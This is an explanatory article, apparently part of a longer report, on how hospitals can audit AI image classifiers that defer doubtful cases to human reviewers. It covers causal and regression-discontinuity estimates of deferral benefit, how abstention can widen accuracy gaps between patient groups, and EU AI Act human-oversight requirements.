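Auditors' mistakes matter when the model's errors are rare. If auditors wrongly dispute 1% of the model's correct answers, they will wrongly report about ten errors in 1,000 photographs, more than the six real ones, so disputed photographs should be checked against a more reliable source, such as a panel or a tissue sample. Auditors may also approve a wrong answer because the photograph misleads them too, as happened with many photographs shown to the dermatologists in Cino and colleagues' study, so some of the photographs on which they agree with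 the model need the same follow-up.

Even a good audit can miss very rare errors. If a screening model misses one cancer in every 1,000 exams it clears, an audit of 1,000 cleared exams has a 37% chance of including no missed cancers. A screening programme also needs to count interval cancers, which takes years.

### When the hospital keeps the model's answers

An audit of answered images measures the model's errors, but it doesn't show whether deferring the other images helped. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, treat deferral as a medical trial treats a drug. The effect on an image is the difference between the result with the human's answer and the result with the model's. It is 1 if only the human is right, −1 if only the model is right, and 0 otherwise. Averaged over the deferred images, this gives

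benefit of deferral = human accuracy on deferred images − model accuracy on deferred images

When a deferral system sends an image to a human reviewer, the model can still label the image and store its answer where the reviewer won't see it. The system can then come close to observing the same image both with and without deferral, whereas a drug trial can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

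Estimating the benefit of deferral reliably requires enough images. Suppose that, of 100 deferred images, the reviewer alone is right on 25 and the model alone on 15. Deferral then improves accuracy on these images by an estimated ten percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 22. With 1,000 images in the same proportions, the interval runs from about 6 to 14.

Checking a deferral policy also requires true labels that don't come from the reviewer. If the hospital treats the reviewer's answer as the truth, she is always right by definition, and every disagreement counts as an error by the model.

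Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferral methods on five datasets, three of them image datasets. The human answers came from existing annotations. The table lists the most accurate method for each image dataset, and its last three columns give the benefit in percentage points.

| Images | Model alone | Human alone | Benefit at 50% coverage | At 80% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10H) | 93.9% | 95.8% | 7.3 | 20.0 | 27.7 |
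| Galaxies | 84.3% | 74.3% | −4.5 | 6.8 | 9.6 |
| Chest X-rays | 83.2% | 87.1% | 14.0 | 20.9 | 17.9 |

The benefits were statistically significant for everyday photographs and X-rays, but not for galaxies after a correction for the hundreds of estimates in the study. At 80% coverage, the galaxy team was 1.3 percentage points more accurate than the model alone, a gain that could be due to chance.

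To decide whether to move the threshold, a hospital needs to know the benefit of deferral for the images closest to it. The average benefit across all deferred images can be large even when the threshold is in the wrong place. On the X-rays, the average benefit per deferred image was largest at 80% coverage, but the team was right on only 87.0% of all images. At 40% coverage, the average benefit was smaller, at 12.3 points, but far more images were deferred and the team was right on 90.2% of all images.

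### Comparing images on either side of the threshold

Sometimes the model's answers to deferred images are not available. Running the model may be expensive, or a company may refuse to give an outside auditor answers that its system never issued. Palomba and colleagues then use a regression discontinuity design, a method that dates from 1960. It compares cases just above a cutoff with cases just below it. Here the cutoff is the deferral threshold, and the cases are images ranked by the score that decides who answers:

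benefit at the threshold = accuracy just above the threshold − accuracy just below it

The human answers images that score just above the deferral threshold, and the model answers those that score just below it. If the two sets of images are otherwise alike, the difference in accuracy between them is the human's advantage over the model near the threshold.

Suppose a system defers every image with a doubt score of 0.30 or more, and the hospital has true labels for 400 images in each of four bands.

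| Doubt score | Who answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 to 0.25 | Model | 88% |
| 0.25 to 0.30 | Model | 84% |
| 0.30 to 0.35 | Reviewer | 91% |
| 0.35 to 0.40 | Reviewer | 89% |

Accuracy falls as doubt rises, so the seven-point difference between the two bands next to the threshold understates the benefit of deferral there. A straight line through the midpoints of the model's two bands gives an accuracy of 82% at the threshold score of 0.30, and a line through the midpoints of the reviewer's bands gives 92%. The estimated benefit at the threshold is therefore ten percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 17.

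A positive result is a reason to defer slightly more images, and a negative one to defer fewer. If only accuracy matters, the reviewer's advantage over the model is zero at the best threshold. If an error costs 100 and a review costs 2, deferral should stop where that advantage falls to two percentage points.

The method assumes continuity at the threshold, meaning that neither the model's expected accuracy nor the human's jumps there. Researchers cannot test this directly, because the human's answers are missing on one side and the model's on the other, but they can look for signs that it is wrong. They can repeat the analysis at a false threshold, where the same party answers on both sides and accuracy should not jump. They can also check whether the number of images changes abruptly at the real threshold.

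On real images, the method gave little usable information. For the best system on each collection, none of the estimates for everyday photographs or X-rays differed significantly from zero. The test sets had only about 2,000 photographs and 900 X-rays, and few were close to any threshold. For galaxies, the estimates were clearly negative at coverages from 20% to 60%, where deferral lowered accuracy at the threshold by 15 to 23 points. But the galaxy collection also failed the checks most clearly, with significant jumps at false thresholds. Most galaxies had nearly the same score, so a tiny change in score could coincide with an abrupt change in accuracy. Some X-ray thresholds also failed the check on the number of images.

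Even a sound estimate of the benefit of deferral applies only at the threshold. A ten-point benefit at a doubt score of 0.30 can't be used to estimate the benefit of deferring an image with a score of 0.01 that the model has confidently mislabelled. If similar groups of reviewers have worked with different thresholds, further assumptions allow an estimate for scores between those thresholds.

The reviewer's reaction to deferral can also break the continuity assumption. If she tries harder when she is told that the model has deferred, the notice itself makes her accuracy jump at the threshold. In the Serengeti experiment, such a notice raised accuracy by three points. If three of the ten points in the example came from extra effort, her ordinary advantage over the model would be seven. Her advantage would still be ten points under the hospital's current practice, but it might shrink if the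 hospital tripled her workload. The study couldn't measure this effect because its annotators labelled the images without any deferral system.

Palomba and colleagues also assume that deferring one image doesn't affect the result for another. The galaxy and mammogram experiments suggest that it can, because people's answers changed with the mix of images they saw. Palomba and colleagues plan to account for deferral's effect on human behaviour in later work.

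A hospital could avoid some of these problems by mixing its random audit images, unmarked, into the reviewer's pile. At the skin clinic, 1,000 audit photographs would make up about 9% of the pile. The reviewer would read them under the same conditions as the deferred ones, so the clinic would learn how she and the model compare at every score. Palomba and colleagues call random deferral impractical or unethical, but an audit adds readings without taking any away from doubtful images. However, the clinic couldn't tell the reviewer which images the model deferred, so it would lose any benefit of telling her.

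### Overall figures can hide harm to a group

A policy can pass all these checks on average and still leave some patients worse off. In this invented example, a model gives answers for 1,000 images and then withholds the 120 it is least confident about.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy when the model answers everything | 95% | 70% | 92.5% |
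| Right answers withheld | 63 | 18 | 81 |
| Wrong answers withheld | 37 | 2 | 39 |
| Accuracy on the remaining answers | 99% | 65% | 95.9% |

Overall accuracy rises by more than three points, but the gap between the groups grows from 25 points to 34. Accuracy for group B falls because the model's errors on it have high confidence scores, so abstention removes mostly correct answers. If the model had withheld the same numbers of right and wrong answers without regard to group, accuracy for group B would have risen to about 82%.

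Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found this pattern in real data in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). They studied three image and two text datasets in which models rely on misleading clues. One task was to detect fluid around the lung on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss patients who have the fluid but no tube. Detecting those patients matters most because they may be undiagnosed and untreated.

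Average accuracy rose in all five collections as the models withheld more answers. Accuracy for the worst-off group fell in a task on celebrities' hair colour in photographs, and it sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell in the X-ray task and a task on birds. In every collection, accuracy for the worst-off group was considerably lower than it would have been if the same numbers of right and wrong answers had been withheld without regard to group.

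The researchers explain this with the margin, which is the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. At a threshold t, the model withholds every answer with a margin between −t and t, so

accuracy = share with margin ≥ t ÷ (share with margin ≥ t + share with margin ≤ −t)

The table applies this to three invented groups whose margins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

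| Average margin | Accuracy when the model answers everything | Accuracy at a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% |
| −0.50 | 31% | 18% |

Abstention helps the first two groups but widens the gap between them, and it lowers the third group's accuracy. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions, a stricter threshold raises accuracy if it starts at 50% or above and lowers it otherwise. In the celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst-off group started below 50% and fell, which fits this rule. The proof doesn't cover the worst-off groups in the X-ray and bird tasks, because their margins were not distributed symmetrically.

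Their remedy is to reduce the gap before adding abstention, by training the model to minimise its loss on whichever group it handles worst. In models trained this way, accuracy for the worst-off group rose consistently as coverage fell, although small gaps remained in the bird and X-ray tasks. The method requires group labels for the training images, which hospitals often lack.

These figures cover only the answers that the model gives. In a deferring system, the withheld images go to a person, who may help one group more than another. Palomba and colleagues report that deferral on the chest X-rays benefited men but not women. At 80% coverage, the estimated benefit was 26 points for men and 14.5 for women, and only the figure for men was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the benefit differed by sex, and a rough calculation from the published results suggests that the gap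 of nearly 12 points could be due to chance.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that abstention can widen gaps between groups when a model's uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented ones. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) tested two ways of abstaining on income data. The uncertainty-based method improved accuracy slightly more than the other, but its false negative rate differed by up to 40 percentage points between groups, with the largest gap between white men and black women.

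Two papers propose remedies. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that most studies check only broad groups and miss harm to small subgroups within them. Its method abstains when the data contradict both possible answers for a subgroup, and uses data from broader groups when a subgroup is small. For medical images, *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) combines deferral with models for particular subgroups. Its method doesn't need to know which group a new patient belongs to. On the paper's own benchmark, it balanced accuracy, equality between groups and human workload better than methods that handle fairness and deferral separately. Jones and colleagues had left open how to account for the downsides of abstention and for unequal coverage between groups.

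An audit has to be large enough to find such harm. If a group makes up 2% of patients, a random sample of 1,000 answers includes only about 20 for that group. Even if all 20 were correct, the upper bound on the group's error rate would be about 14%. The hospital therefore has to sample small groups more heavily, and to do that it needs to know which patients belong to them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes this easier by extending a legal basis for processing sensitive personal data to organisations that use high-risk AI systems. They may process such data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary.

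### What the law requires of human review

That regulation amends the EU's AI Act, which generally requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Where appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. For most systems, the article doesn't require a person to check every output, so it doesn't by itself rule out a model that handles some images without human review.

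The EU AI Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. According to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, one of the two people may be the person operating the system.

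Two checks are much safer than one only if the checkers make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm 9%. If the same lookalikes fool both checkers, the figure stays at 30%. A face-recognition program selects lookalikes, so the true figure is probably higher than 9%.

None of these duties applies yet. *Article 14* takes effect on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification. It takes effect on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products such as medical devices. The Annex III date was originally 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

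The rules for medical images may change again before then. The industry body MedTech Europe reports that the 2026 amendments kept medical devices under both the AI Act and the EU's device regulations. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would exempt AI medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. The Commission could still write human oversight into the device rules, and the law firm Hogan Lovells expects much of the Act's content to return through those rules. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee has backed a version that keeps most of the proposal, but the proposal is not yet law.

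Whether a hospital may let AI read an image without a clinician depends largely on the use for which regulators have approved the product, and approval for one task doesn't extend to another. Transpara, for example, is approved only as an aid to a physician. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a program called IDx-DR to screen retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image.

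A hospital can meet the human oversight requirements in Article 14 of the EU AI Act without improving its diagnoses, because the article sets no minimum accuracy for the person overseeing the model. A reviewer may be trained, warned about automation bias and able to override the model, and still be less accurate than the model on the images it defers.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A hospital can use a checklist to confirm that it has a reviewer and an override button. To find out whether the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces, the hospital has to compare her answers and the model's with the true labels.
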